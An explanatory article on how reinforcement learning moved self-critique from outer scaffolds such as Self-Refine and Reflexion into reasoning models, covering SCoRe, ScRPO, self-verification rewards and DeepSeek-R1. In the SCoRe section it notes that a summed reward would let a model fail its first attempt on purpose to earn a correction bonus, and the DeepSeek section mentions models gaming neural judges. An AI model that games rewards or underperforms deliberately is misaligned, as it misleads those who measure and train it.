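# How reinforcement learning moved self-critique from outer scaffolds into the reasoning of language models

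## What did reflection look like when a scaffold supplied it?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the text before it. Reflection is text in which the model re-examines something it has already written in the same task, for example by rechecking a sum or criticizing its own draft. In 2023, models mostly reflected when an outside program prompted them for an answer, then a criticism of it, then a better answer. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) do much of this within their own reasoning, without such prompts. This shift came mostly from changes in training, particularly reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward.

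### Base models, traces and scaffolds

Developers build a model in stages. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Given a question, a base model may well continue with another question instead of an answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example texts, usually requests paired with good responses. In their survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) point out that good examples are hard to get in quantity. Training with a reward avoids this problem because nobody has to demonstrate the behaviour first.

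A model's chain of thought, or trace, is the text it writes while working towards its answer. Writing the steps down helps because later tokens depend on earlier ones, so the model can use intermediate results already in the trace. A reasoning model has learned in training to write a long trace before it answers.

A scaffold is a program outside the model that decides when to call it, which prompts to use, and what to do with the outputs. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "harness" and defines an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. The model alone keeps nothing from one call to the next, so if a second call is to work on the draft from the first, the scaffold has to paste that draft into the new prompt.

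### One loop, call by call

The critique-and-revise loop is a scaffold that asks a model for an answer, then for a criticism of it, then for a revision. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, built a well-known early version out of a single off-the-shelf model, three prompts and a short program. They trained nothing. Stripped down, the program looks like this, where M is a call to the model, x the problem, y an answer, fb a piece of feedback, and each p a prompt containing worked examples of what the call should produce:

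```
y_0 = M(p_generate, x)
for t = 0, 1, 2, ...
    fb_t = M(p_feedback, x, y_t)
    if stop(fb_t, t): return y_t
    y_(t+1) = M(p_refine, x, y_0, fb_0, ..., y_t, fb_t)
```

For arithmetic, the model wrote its solutions as small Python programs. One problem in the prompts asks for the price of a cup if twenty dozen cups cost $1,200 less than half a dozen plates at $6,000 each. The plates cost $36,000, so the 240 cups cost $34,800, or $145 each. Madaan and colleagues chose a problem that Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model at the time, had failed on. They wrote the criticism and the correction by hand, to give the model an example of the whole cycle to follow.

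1. The scaffold sends the problem with the generation prompt, whose examples pair questions with Python solutions. The draft that comes back sets the price of a cup equal to the price of a plate and returns 6,000.
2. The scaffold sends the problem and the draft to the same model with the feedback prompt. Beneath the draft this prompt places the flat statement "There is an error in the code above", puts the error down to a misreading of the question, and asks for a check of the code block by block. The feedback passes the lines about plates and objects to the line about cups.
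3. The scaffold applies its stop test. It would return the draft if the feedback contained an agreed signal that all was well, or if the loop had reached its limit, which the experiments set at four rounds. Neither holds, so it carries on.
4. The scaffold sends everything so far with the refinement prompt, which asks for a rewrite. The new program multiplies out the plates, subtracts 1,200, divides by 240 and returns 145.
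5. The scaffold requests feedback on the new answer and applies the stop test again.

The model writes the draft, the criticism and the revision, and the scaffold sets their order. The scaffold requests criticism after every draft, good or bad, and then a revision unless the stop test ends the loop. That test is a line of code, even when it checks a phrase or a score that the model wrote. The arithmetic prompt presupposes an error in the draft, so people made that judgement before the model wrote anything.

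The hand-written criticism mistakenly gives 36,000 minus 1,200 as the cost of one cup, when it is the cost of all 240, and the rewrite corrects this. Models could sometimes recover from flawed feedback too. Madaan and colleagues examined 70 outputs from the arithmetic and code-optimization tasks, half of them successes, and in a third of the successes the revision had worked although the feedback was partly wrong. But faulty feedback caused most of the failures. In 33% of them the feedback located the error in the wrong place, in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix, and in the remaining 6% the model botched the revision itself.

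Across seven tasks, including dialogue, code and inventing acronyms, the loop raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average over a single call to the same model. Much of that average comes from tasks where a person or GPT-4 judged which of two outputs was better. In arithmetic, where an answer is right or wrong, the loop had almost no effect: GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-4 from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems, even though every worked example in the prompt contained a mistake. When the scaffold checked the answer key and requested a revision only if the current answer was wrong, the gains grew to 4.8 points for GPT-3.5, 1.4 for ChatGPT and 0.7 for GPT-4. So these models could fix some wrong answers once something else had identified them, but had more trouble identifying them on their own.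 Other researchers soon found the same weakness in prompted self-critique elsewhere.

The loop also needed a model that could draft, give feedback and revise. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, wrote acceptable drafts but could not keep to the feedback format. Even when given feedback, it often repeated its old answer or drifted into an imaginary conversation. When ChatGPT supplied the feedback and revisions for Vicuna's drafts, the arithmetic score rose from 24% to 40.5%. Swapping in another model is easy in a scaffold because it calls the writer and the critic separately.

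### Reflexion: a verdict from the task, and a memory

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the other well-known scaffold of that year, gets its verdicts from a separate Evaluator. An Actor attempts the task, the Evaluator scores the attempt, and a Self-Reflection model writes a short lesson from the attempt and its score. The scaffold adds the lesson to the Actor's prompt and restarts the task. It keeps between one and three lessons, to save space in the prompt, and repeats until the Evaluator passes the attempt or the trials run out.

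The Evaluator varied with the task. For factual questions, it compared the Actor's answer with a reference answer that the Actor never saw. For tasks in a simulated household, one version was a hand-written rule that triggered reflection if the Actor repeated an action with the same result more than three times or took more than 30 actions. For programming, the model wrote up to six tests of its own, and the scaffold ran them.

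One household task was to examine a mug under a desk lamp. On the first trial, the Actor searched the drawers, found a mug on desk 1, overlooked the lamp beside it, walked to desk 2 and twice tried to switch on a lamp that was not there. The reflection afterwards attributed the failure to looking for the mug before the lamp, which is a doubtful diagnosis, but it also recorded that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second trial, the Actor went straight to desk 1, took the mug and turned on the lamp.

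With the hand-written rule as Evaluator, the system completed 130 of 134 such errands. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, it solved 91%, while GPT-4 solved 80% in a single attempt. On MBPP, a second Python set, it did slightly worse than plain GPT-4 (77.1% against 80.1%) because the tests it wrote for itself were less reliable there. Solutions that passed all of those tests were still wrong about 16% of the time, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, so the scaffold often stopped early with a wrong answer.

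Shinn and colleagues also tested the system's parts separately on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. Adding tests without written reflection left the score at 60%, adding reflection without tests lowered it to 52%, and adding both raised it to 68%. The drop to 52% amounts to only four problems, so it deserves some caution. Their explanation is plausible, though: without tests, the model could not tell whether its program already worked, and because the loop required an edit every time, it sometimes broke working programs.

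They called the method "verbal reinforcement" because the lessons replace the changes that ordinary reinforcement learning makes to the weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Here the weights stay the same. Zhang and colleagues write in their survey that the improvements from this kind of prompting last for a single session. Without the memory, the Actor will search the drawers again.

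### An object level and a meta level

Psychologists had a vocabulary for such arrangements long before language models existed. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) wanted to explain how people judge and steer their own learning, for example how a student decides which items to study longer and when to stop. They split cognition into an object level, which does work such as searching memory for a name, and a meta level, which holds a running model of that work. In monitoring, information from the object level updates the meta level's model. In control, the meta level makes the object level start, continue or stop an activity. The object level has no model of the meta level.

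Monitoring and control are logically independent, and Nelson and Narens sketched systems with only one of the two. A mechanism without feedback exerts control but doesn't monitor the result, while a time traveller forbidden to alter history can only monitor. A system with both can still go wrong if its monitoring is poor. In an earlier experiment by Nelson and a colleague, students had to study each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, but they later recalled 49%. Presumably they followed this stopping rule and were misled by the feeling of having learned an item.

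The two scaffolds fit the scheme fairly well.

| Part of the framework | Self-Refine | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| Object level | The draft and its revisions | The Actor's attempts |
| Monitoring | The feedback call | The Evaluator's score and the reflection on it |
| The meta level's model | The drafts and feedback that the scaffold pastes into the prompt | The stored lessons and the record of the latest attempt |
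| Control | The stop test and the call for a revision | The decision to restart, with the lessons in the prompt |

The fit is imperfect in places. A sentence of feedback such as "use the total for the plates" both identifies a fault and prescribes an action, so it is partly monitoring and partly control. In both systems, the meta level is also split between a model that writes assessments and a program that acts on them.

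*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a test suite for language models, separates systems that monitor without controlling, systems that control without monitoring because they apply one blanket policy to right and wrong outputs alike, and systems that couple the two. A loop that revises a fixed number of times regardless of the feedback applies such a blanket policy. So does Reflexion without its tests, and the harmful edits that Shinn and colleagues described are what one would expect from it. In the arithmetic experiment, by contrast, the answer key supplied perfect monitoring from outside and left the loop's control unchanged.

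Later scaffolds adopted the framework explicitly. *Knowing When to Critique* (2025) assigns the object level and the monitoring to separate agents, arguing that a model that generates and evaluates in one call tends to favour its own output. In the scaffold of *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026), attempts at a solution form the object level, while the model's self-assessments and a learned decision rule form the meta level. The paper cautions that this is an operational translation, not a literal model of human memory. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), observes that many papers use "metacognition" to mean plain reflection and revision, which matches the psychological concept only loosely. There is also dispute over whether the term applies to the model, the scaffold or the two together, but "monitoring" and "control" are useful labels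 for what each part does in either case.

### The same problem in a single trace

A reasoning model receives the question about the cups once and answers once. An invented trace, much shorter than a real one would be, might run:

> There are 20 × 12 = 240 cups and 6 plates. A plate costs 6,000, so a cup costs 6,000. Wait, the question compares the total for the cups with the total for the plates. The plates come to 6 × 6,000 = 36,000. The cups come to 36,000 − 1,200 = 34,800. One cup is 34,800 / 240 = 145. Check: 240 × 145 = 34,800, and adding 1,200 gives 36,000. Each cup costs 145 dollars.

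The trace follows the same steps as the scaffold's loop: a draft, an objection, a revision and a second check that finds no errors. The model writes "wait" where the scaffold would have requested feedback, and ends the trace where the stop test would have returned an answer. It generates both as ordinary tokens, without a prompt that points out an error or code that sets when to criticize the draft.

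Real reasoning traces have a recognisable structure. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) annotated 400 of them, 100 from each of four tasks, and divided them into a definition of the problem, a first full attempt, one or more "reconstruction" cycles and a final decision. The definition and the final decision were about as long in one task as in another, and most of the variation in length came from the reconstructions. In the shorter reconstructions, the model often went back over a breakdown of the problem that it had already examined, sometimes repeatedly, or abandoned a new one half-way. *Meta-R1* (2025) reports that models of this family write words such as "wait" and "alternatively" when they change strategy, so these revision markers are convenient to count.

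In a scaffold, drafting and criticising are separate calls, so an engineer can read the feedback, replace the critic or change the stop test. That separation is lost in a reasoning trace, where both happen in one stream of text. It was never complete even in a scaffold, because a critic that runs on the same weights as the writer has the same blind spots. Han, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, count using the same model as generator and monitor among the structural weaknesses of reflection in language models, and they class Self-Refine and Reflexion as reflective reasoning along with chain-of-thought prompting.

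A trace is also easier to misread than the output of a feedback call, which contains criticism because the model was prompted to criticize. A "wait" in a trace could come from an internal assessment that the last step looked wrong, or it could be a habit of style that appears after right and wrong steps alike. People's introspective reports raise a similar problem, and Nelson and Narens sensibly treated them as data that a theory has to explain, with measurable accuracy and distortions. They did not assume that such reports give a true view of the underlying process.

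### Two things "internalization" can mean

Researchers often say that training has internalized self-correction. Broadly, this means that the weights have changed so that the model either takes the steps a scaffold used to make it take, now without the scaffold, or gets the benefit of those steps without taking them. These two outcomes are easy to confuse.

In the first sense, the loop still runs, but inside the trace. The model writes 6,000, then writes an objection, and arrives at 145. Zhang and colleagues use the word mainly in this sense when they describe reinforcement learning that builds reflective feedback loops into a model's parameters and so strengthens its ability to find and fix errors. Each check still adds text to generate every time someone uses the model.

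In the second case, the first attempt already has the benefit of reflection, and no loop runs. The model reads the question and goes straight to 34,800 divided by 240. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims for this. During training, the model makes an attempt, receives feedback from the task, writes a reflection and tries again with the reflection in view. Reinforcement learning rewards both attempts. The model is then trained to produce the successful second attempt from the original problem alone, because feedback from the task is usually missing once people are using the model. *Towards Effective Experiential Learning* (2026) does something similar with outside guidance. The model solves problems with stored experience in its prompt, then rewrites the solutions to remove references to that experience. The method fine-tunes the model on a mixture of the guided and rewritten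 solutions.

Accuracy can rise after training because the model corrects more of its mistakes or because it gets more first attempts right. To tell these apart, one has to look at the intermediate answers and count how many traces go from a wrong answer to the right one and how many have the right one from the start. One training run can also produce both changes, which makes the counts harder to interpret, because a model that gets more first attempts right has fewer errors left to correct.

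## How were models first trained to revise their own answers?

Researchers turned to training after finding that prompts alone did not make models good critics of their own reasoning. Self-Refine had barely improved arithmetic scores unless the scaffold used an answer key to identify wrong answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that this problem was general, and that repeated revision without an answer key often made answers worse.

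### Self-critique without the answer key

Huang and colleagues prompted models to answer a question, review the answer, and answer again using the review, for up to two rounds. They first let the scaffold check answers against the answer key and stop as soon as one was right, as Reflexion had done with factual questions. Then they removed the key, so the model had to decide whether to keep its answer, a setting they called intrinsic self-correction. The table gives the percentage of right answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday matters.

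| Model and questions | Single answer | Loop with the key | One round without it | Two rounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

The GPT-4 rows come from samples of 200 questions, so the model's first drop on GSM8K amounts to eight questions. The gains with the answer key also look better than they are, because even a random new guess on a multiple-choice question sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one, and the key keeps right answers from being changed.

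Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When a revision changed whether the answer was correct, it more often made it wrong. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. The wording of the review prompt also affected accuracy. "Find problems with your answer" implies that there are some, and on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options are fairly plausible, it probably nudged the model towards another option. A more neutral request to verify the answer reduced accuracy less, with GPT-4-Turbo scoring 91.0% on GSM8K compared with 91.5% without review. But none of the three prompts they compared did better than no review.

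Some earlier gains from revision arose because the first prompt was unclear. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words, but only the feedback made clear that every word had to appear. When Huang and colleagues moved that requirement into the first prompt, the model used 81.8% of the words in a single call, compared with 67.0% with the original loop. Adding the loop to the improved prompt lowered the share to 75.1%.

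Results since then have been more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) and found that Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K from a prompted revision. The same revision turned 19.1% of its right answers into wrong ones, so a large overall gain can hide many new errors. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors on a harder set of word problems, while a stronger DeepSeek model corrected only 16.7%, and suggested that strong models make fewer but deeper errors. That may be right, but the DeepSeek model solved 94% of 500 problems, so its correction rate is based on only about 30 errors, of which it corrected about five.

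So a prompt could make a model more or less willing to revise, but it did not reliably improve the model's judgement of when to do so. There was still reason to think training might improve it. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) point out that models often fail on problems they have the knowledge to solve. For example, a strong model can often fill in part of a proof when given the rest, even when it can't write the whole proof from scratch. A first attempt, even a flawed one, might help in the same way.

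### Constitutional AI: learning the revised answer

Anthropic had already trained a model on the output of a critique-and-revise loop, though for a different purpose. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests and explain why, without paying people to label harmful answers. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to draw out bad behaviour. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model recommended an app. They then prompted it to critique anything harmful or illegal in its draft, and it pointed to the invasion of privacy. When they prompted it to rewrite the answer, it advised against the hack.

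The scaffold repeated this cycle of critique and revision four times for each of about 183,000 requests, drawing at random from 16 written principles that stressed different kinds of harm. Bai and colleagues then discarded the critiques and paired each revised answer with its original request. They mixed these pairs with ordinary helpful answers and fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the mixture.

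That model never saw a draft followed by a criticism, so it had no example of revision to imitate. It learned to give answers like the revised ones straight away, internalizing the benefit of revision without the steps. People who compared the models in conversation judged it less harmful than the purely helpful model but also less helpful. It remained more harmful than a model trained on human judgements of harm. A later stage of reinforcement learning, with rewards based on a model's own comparisons of pairs of answers, reduced the harm much further. That stage rewarded finished answers, so the model still got no practice in revising.

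The written critiques may have helped less than expected. When Bai and colleagues skipped them and asked for a revision directly, small models did worse, but large ones did about as well. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were still usually less harmful than its original answers. Presumably the request to remove harmful content was enough guidance. A request to remove all errors is less helpful in mathematics, because the model still has to find them. Huang and colleagues likewise suggest that models can recognize an inappropriate response more reliably than a flaw in their own reasoning.

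### Why imitating corrections failed

Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to train a model to revise its own answers. The model made two attempts at each problem. After the first, the researchers told it that there "might be an error in the solution above" and asked it to correct any error and rewrite the solution. They used the same prompt whether the first attempt was right or wrong. During training, an automatic checker compared the model's answers with the answer key, but the model had no such help afterwards.

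"Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning" first tested supervised fine-tuning on Gemini 1.5 Flash, using MATH, a set of competition problems. In a method based on STaR, the researchers sampled many two-attempt traces from the model, kept those that went from wrong to right, and trained the model to imitate them. They ran this process three times. In another method, Pair-SFT, they paired a wrong solution with a right solution to the same problem, as if the second were a correction of the first, and trained the model on these pairs. They also tried adding examples in which both attempts were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone.

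The table shows the results on 500 test problems and those of SCoRe, the method they eventually developed. "Fixed" is the percentage of all problems where a wrong first attempt became right, and "spoiled" is the percentage where a right one became wrong.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
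| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Every STaR training example changed a wrong answer to a right one, and the resulting model still changed right answers to wrong ones at least as often as before. When right-to-right examples were added, the models changed their answers less often. The model trained with Pair-SFT on such examples never turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse", in which the model writes the best first attempt it can and then repeats it with cosmetic edits or none. They measured how much text changed between attempts and found that the fine-tuned models often changed nothing.

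The other problem was that the examples contained the original model's mistakes, but fine-tuning changed the mistakes the model made. To test this, Kumar and colleagues tracked a model as it trained with Pair-SFT. It got better at correcting first attempts written by the original model, but worse at correcting its own.

### SCoRe's two stages

Reinforcement learning removes the mismatch, since the model practises on attempts it has just written, but it does not prevent the collapse. When Kumar and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for a correct second attempt, both attempts improved but the gap between them did not widen, and the model soon stopped changing its answers. On the training problems, a model can earn the full reward either by learning to correct itself or by learning to get the answer right the first time and then copy it. The reward does not favour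 correction, although correction is the skill that would carry over to new problems.

SCoRe, short for Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning, makes copying a worse bargain. Its first stage rewards only the second attempt and holds the first attempt where it was. With the minor terms left out, training maximizes the average of

```
r(y2) - β · KL(first attempts now, first attempts of the base model)
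```

Here r(y2) is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for a first attempt differ from the starting model's. (Kumar and colleagues call this the base model, although it had already learned to follow instructions.) The weight β sets how strongly training penalizes this difference, and they used 0.1 for mathematics. Since first attempts have to stay about as faulty as they were, the model can increase its reward only by writing better second attempts. This constraint is meant to break the model's habit of copying its first answer before the main training begins.

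The second stage rewards both attempts and loosens the restraint on the first. It also adds a bonus to the second attempt's reward:

```
reward for second attempt = r2 + α · (r2 - r1),   with α = 10
```

Changing a wrong answer to a right one therefore gives a reward of 1 + 10 = 11. Keeping a right answer gives 1, staying wrong gives 0, and changing a right answer to a wrong one gives −10. Samples with higher rewards influence the weights more, so a corrected answer has much more effect than a repeated one.

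Kumar and colleagues credited each attempt only with its own reward, so training did not encourage the model to get its first attempt wrong on purpose, which would earn 0. If the rewards for both attempts were added together, a model that deliberately failed and then corrected itself would collect 11, while one that was right twice would collect 2. In a separate test, they counted most of the second attempt's reward towards the first as well, using a smaller bonus and ordinary reinforcement learning, and the model again collapsed into repeating itself.

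In one example, the trained model had to find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. It first calculated 4 · 6 · 8 = 192, but wrongly gave the remainder as 1. After the fixed prompt, it replaced 8 with 1, its remainder when divided by 7, before multiplying. This gave 24, which leaves the correct remainder of 3.

### What the gains consisted of

SCoRe improved self-correction on MATH by 15.6 points. Before training, the model's second attempt scored 11.2 points lower than its first, and after training it scored 4.4 points higher. Most of this improvement came from the model learning to leave right answers alone. The share of problems where it changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, which accounts for 14.4 of the 15.6 points. The share where it fixed a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. However, the trained model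 also made fewer wrong first attempts, and the proportion of those it fixed rose from just under 10% to 14.5%.

The more relevant comparison for users is between a single answer before training, right 52.6% of the time, and the final answer after training, right 64.4% of the time. Of those 11.8 points, 7.4 come from better first attempts and 4.4 from revision. The same training run thus produced both kinds of internalization, since the model revises more usefully and has less need to revise. Kumar and colleagues also trained a model with rewards only for a single attempt. It reached 61.8% on its first attempt but fell to 59.4% when prompted to revise. SCoRe's final answers are 2.6 points more accurate than that model's first attempts, but SCoRe has to write every solution twice.

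Revising a solution can be a better use of compute than writing another independent one. With 32 solutions allowed per problem, a majority vote among 32 independent ones raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Writing 16, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points.

The case for learned revision is stronger in programming. Kumar and colleagues used SCoRe to train Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval, two sets of Python problems that Reflexion had also used. First-attempt accuracy fell slightly, from 53.7% to 52.4%, but second-attempt accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.6%. The share of problems that revision fixed nearly doubled, from 7.9% to 15.2%. A model trained with Pair-SFT was almost as good as the SCoRe model at repairing another model's faulty programs, but it made its own programs slightly worse when it revised them.

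In mathematics, revision raised accuracy by 4.4 points with the full method, but by only 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. Replacing reinforcement learning with STaR in the second stage also reduced the gain to 2.2 points and made both attempts much less accurate.

SCoRe moved part of the loop into the model. The trained model decides whether to change anything and what to change, but a scaffold still prompts it to make a second attempt every time. Kumar and colleagues noticed that the model occasionally corrected itself mid-attempt, although the reward had no term for this. They trained it on a single round of revision, and when they tested it over ten attempts, accuracy rose slightly after the second and then levelled off.

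Reinforcement learning also needs some successful attempts to reinforce. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined this with models that reasoned poorly in Korean. It reports that ordinary reinforcement learning neither taught these models to correct their own wrong solutions nor noticeably improved their reasoning in Korean.

### Rewarding the reflection

In SCoRe, the model goes from one solution to the next without writing a diagnosis in between. *ScRPO* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to write that diagnosis. The method alternates between practice on mathematics problems and review of past errors. During practice, it collects wrong solutions to problems that the model gets right between a third and two thirds of the time. Every fifth training step, it shows the model some of these solutions and asks for a diagnosis of what went wrong,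 followed by a corrected solution. The diagnosis earns a reward if the corrected answer is right. The update excludes the solution's tokens, so the model learns which diagnoses tend to lead to a correct answer.

Li and colleagues applied this to two small reasoning models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 58.8% to 64.8% for the smaller model and from 74.6% to 77.8% for the larger. Rewarding right answers with a standard algorithm gave 62.5% and 76.4%, so training on past errors added 2.3 points for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger. Prompting the original models to check their own answers, without further training, added 0.4 points for the smaller model and nothing for the larger.

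During training, the prompt labels the solution as wrong, so the model practises explaining errors but not detecting them. The benchmarks contain new problems without that label, so something from training did carry over. It is hard to tell from accuracy alone whether the models became better at checking their work within the trace or took better first steps, particularly because they already wrote long traces with many checks.

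*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* also trains the model so that it can later do tasks without reflection. During training, the model retries a task only if its first attempt scores below a threshold. Before retrying, it writes a reflection, which receives the same reward as the second attempt. Reflections that lead to a success go into a memory that the model can draw on when it writes later ones.

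Shi, Chen and colleagues tested their method on two grid puzzles and a question-answering task with a search tool. In Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto targets, and in Frozen Lake the player crosses ice without falling into a hole. The model received no rules for either puzzle and earned a reward only for finishing. The scores below run from 0 to 1. In the last column, the model still made two attempts, but before the second it saw its first attempt and a general instruction to do better instead of a written reflection.

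| Task and model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Full method | Without written reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Sokoban, Olmo-3-7B | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-4B | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Frozen Lake, Olmo-3-7B | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Search questions, Qwen3-4B | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Search questions, Olmo-3-7B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

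The full method beat ordinary reinforcement learning in every test with roughly the same amount of training computation. Reflection's contribution varied a good deal. For Qwen3-4B on Sokoban, retrying and learning from the successful retries raised the score from 0.06 to 0.59 without any written reflection. On Frozen Lake, the same model did much worse without reflection than under ordinary reinforcement learning. The memory made little difference in most cases, and Olmo-3-7B did slightly better on Sokoban without it, perhaps because the memory stored some bad advice early on.

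As in Constitutional AI, the finished model benefits from a loop that it no longer has to run. The method also differs from SCoRe in that the model reflects after getting outside feedback from the puzzle on its first attempt. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the model could have found its mistake alone.

### Rewarding the verdict

Huang and colleagues had identified judgement as the weak point. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models by rewarding judgement directly. In each round of training, the model solved mathematics problems and an automatic checker labelled the solutions right or wrong. The model then reread its own solutions and judged each one. It earned a reward when its verdict matched the label, but none for solving the problems. Half the solutions in each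 batch were right and half wrong, so a model that always gave the same verdict would do no better than chance.

The models nevertheless became about as good at solving problems as models trained for the same number of steps to give right answers. Averaged over six benchmarks, they scored 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, from the smallest model to the largest, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for models trained on answers. They also wrote less. The largest used about 1,150 tokens per problem, while the model of the same size trained on answers used nearly 4,500. Training on answers was not a very demanding comparison, though. On MATH problems, it raised the accuracy of a majority vote among the smallest model's answers from 52.2% to 54.2%, while training on verdicts raised it to 55.2%.

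Chen and colleagues argue that learning to judge solutions makes a model better at solving problems, but not the reverse. Their evidence for this is weaker for larger models. They asked each model to judge solutions written by a different model. Training the smallest model to judge raised its accuracy on this task from 45.6% to 62.3%, while training it to solve left its accuracy almost unchanged at 46.0%. The largest model, which at 7 billion parameters is still small by current standards, improved about equally with either kind of training. Its accuracy rose from 64.5% to 69.5% when trained to judge and to 68.8% when trained to solve.

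To test whether the better judgement helped with solving problems, they had GPT-4.1 plant mistakes in partial solutions to 1,545 problems and had the models continue from there. The model trained on verdicts reached the right answer more often than the untrained model or the one trained on answers. It wasn't prompted to look for errors, so here the model seems to critique and revise its work within its own reasoning. Alternating between the two rewards gave the best overall results, with averages of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%.

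The Chinese company Meituan used the idea on a much larger scale. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes adding rewards for self-verification to the training of a model with 560 billion parameters. The training system switches to verification when progress in solving problems stalls, and it concentrates on difficult cases. Verdicts are easier to get right than solutions, so a model could earn rewards without getting better at the task. To prevent this, the system ties the influence of each verdict to the quality of the solution under review. The team reports faster learning and better solutions but gives no figures for this step. Several of Chen's co-authors also work at Meituan, so the report is more a sign that the company found the method worth using than an independent test of it.

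## How can a reward for the final answer alone teach a model to check itself?

SCoRe prompted the model for a second attempt, and the methods that followed it rewarded a diagnosis or a verdict. The Chinese company DeepSeek did neither when it trained R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run built on an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer passes an automatic test. During the run, R1-Zero's reasoning traces grew longer and included more verification, reflection and alternative approaches. Self-checking can earn an outcome reward indirectly, by turning an attempt that would have failed into one that succeeds. Whether that is enough to teach self-checking depends on how the training algorithm assigns credit and how well the model can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

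### What DeepSeek rewarded

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, without first fine-tuning it on example reasoning. Researchers call this approach zero-RL. Guo and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning because they suspected that human solutions would limit what the model could discover. One reason was that written solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that went into them.

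To get answers from a base model, DeepSeek placed each question in a template describing a conversation in which an assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then gives the answer. The template specified tags to surround each part, but it contained no worked example and no instruction to check anything.

Training used two equally weighted rewards, one for accuracy and one for format. For mathematics problems, the accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, the system ran the code against test cases. The format reward went to traces that kept their reasoning inside the tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning, so a trace that reached the right answer got the same accuracy reward whether it contained three checks or none. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, which are hard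 to check automatically. It also avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning, because in long training runs a model tends to find ways to raise its score from such a judge without getting better at the task.

In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on a single attempt at the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

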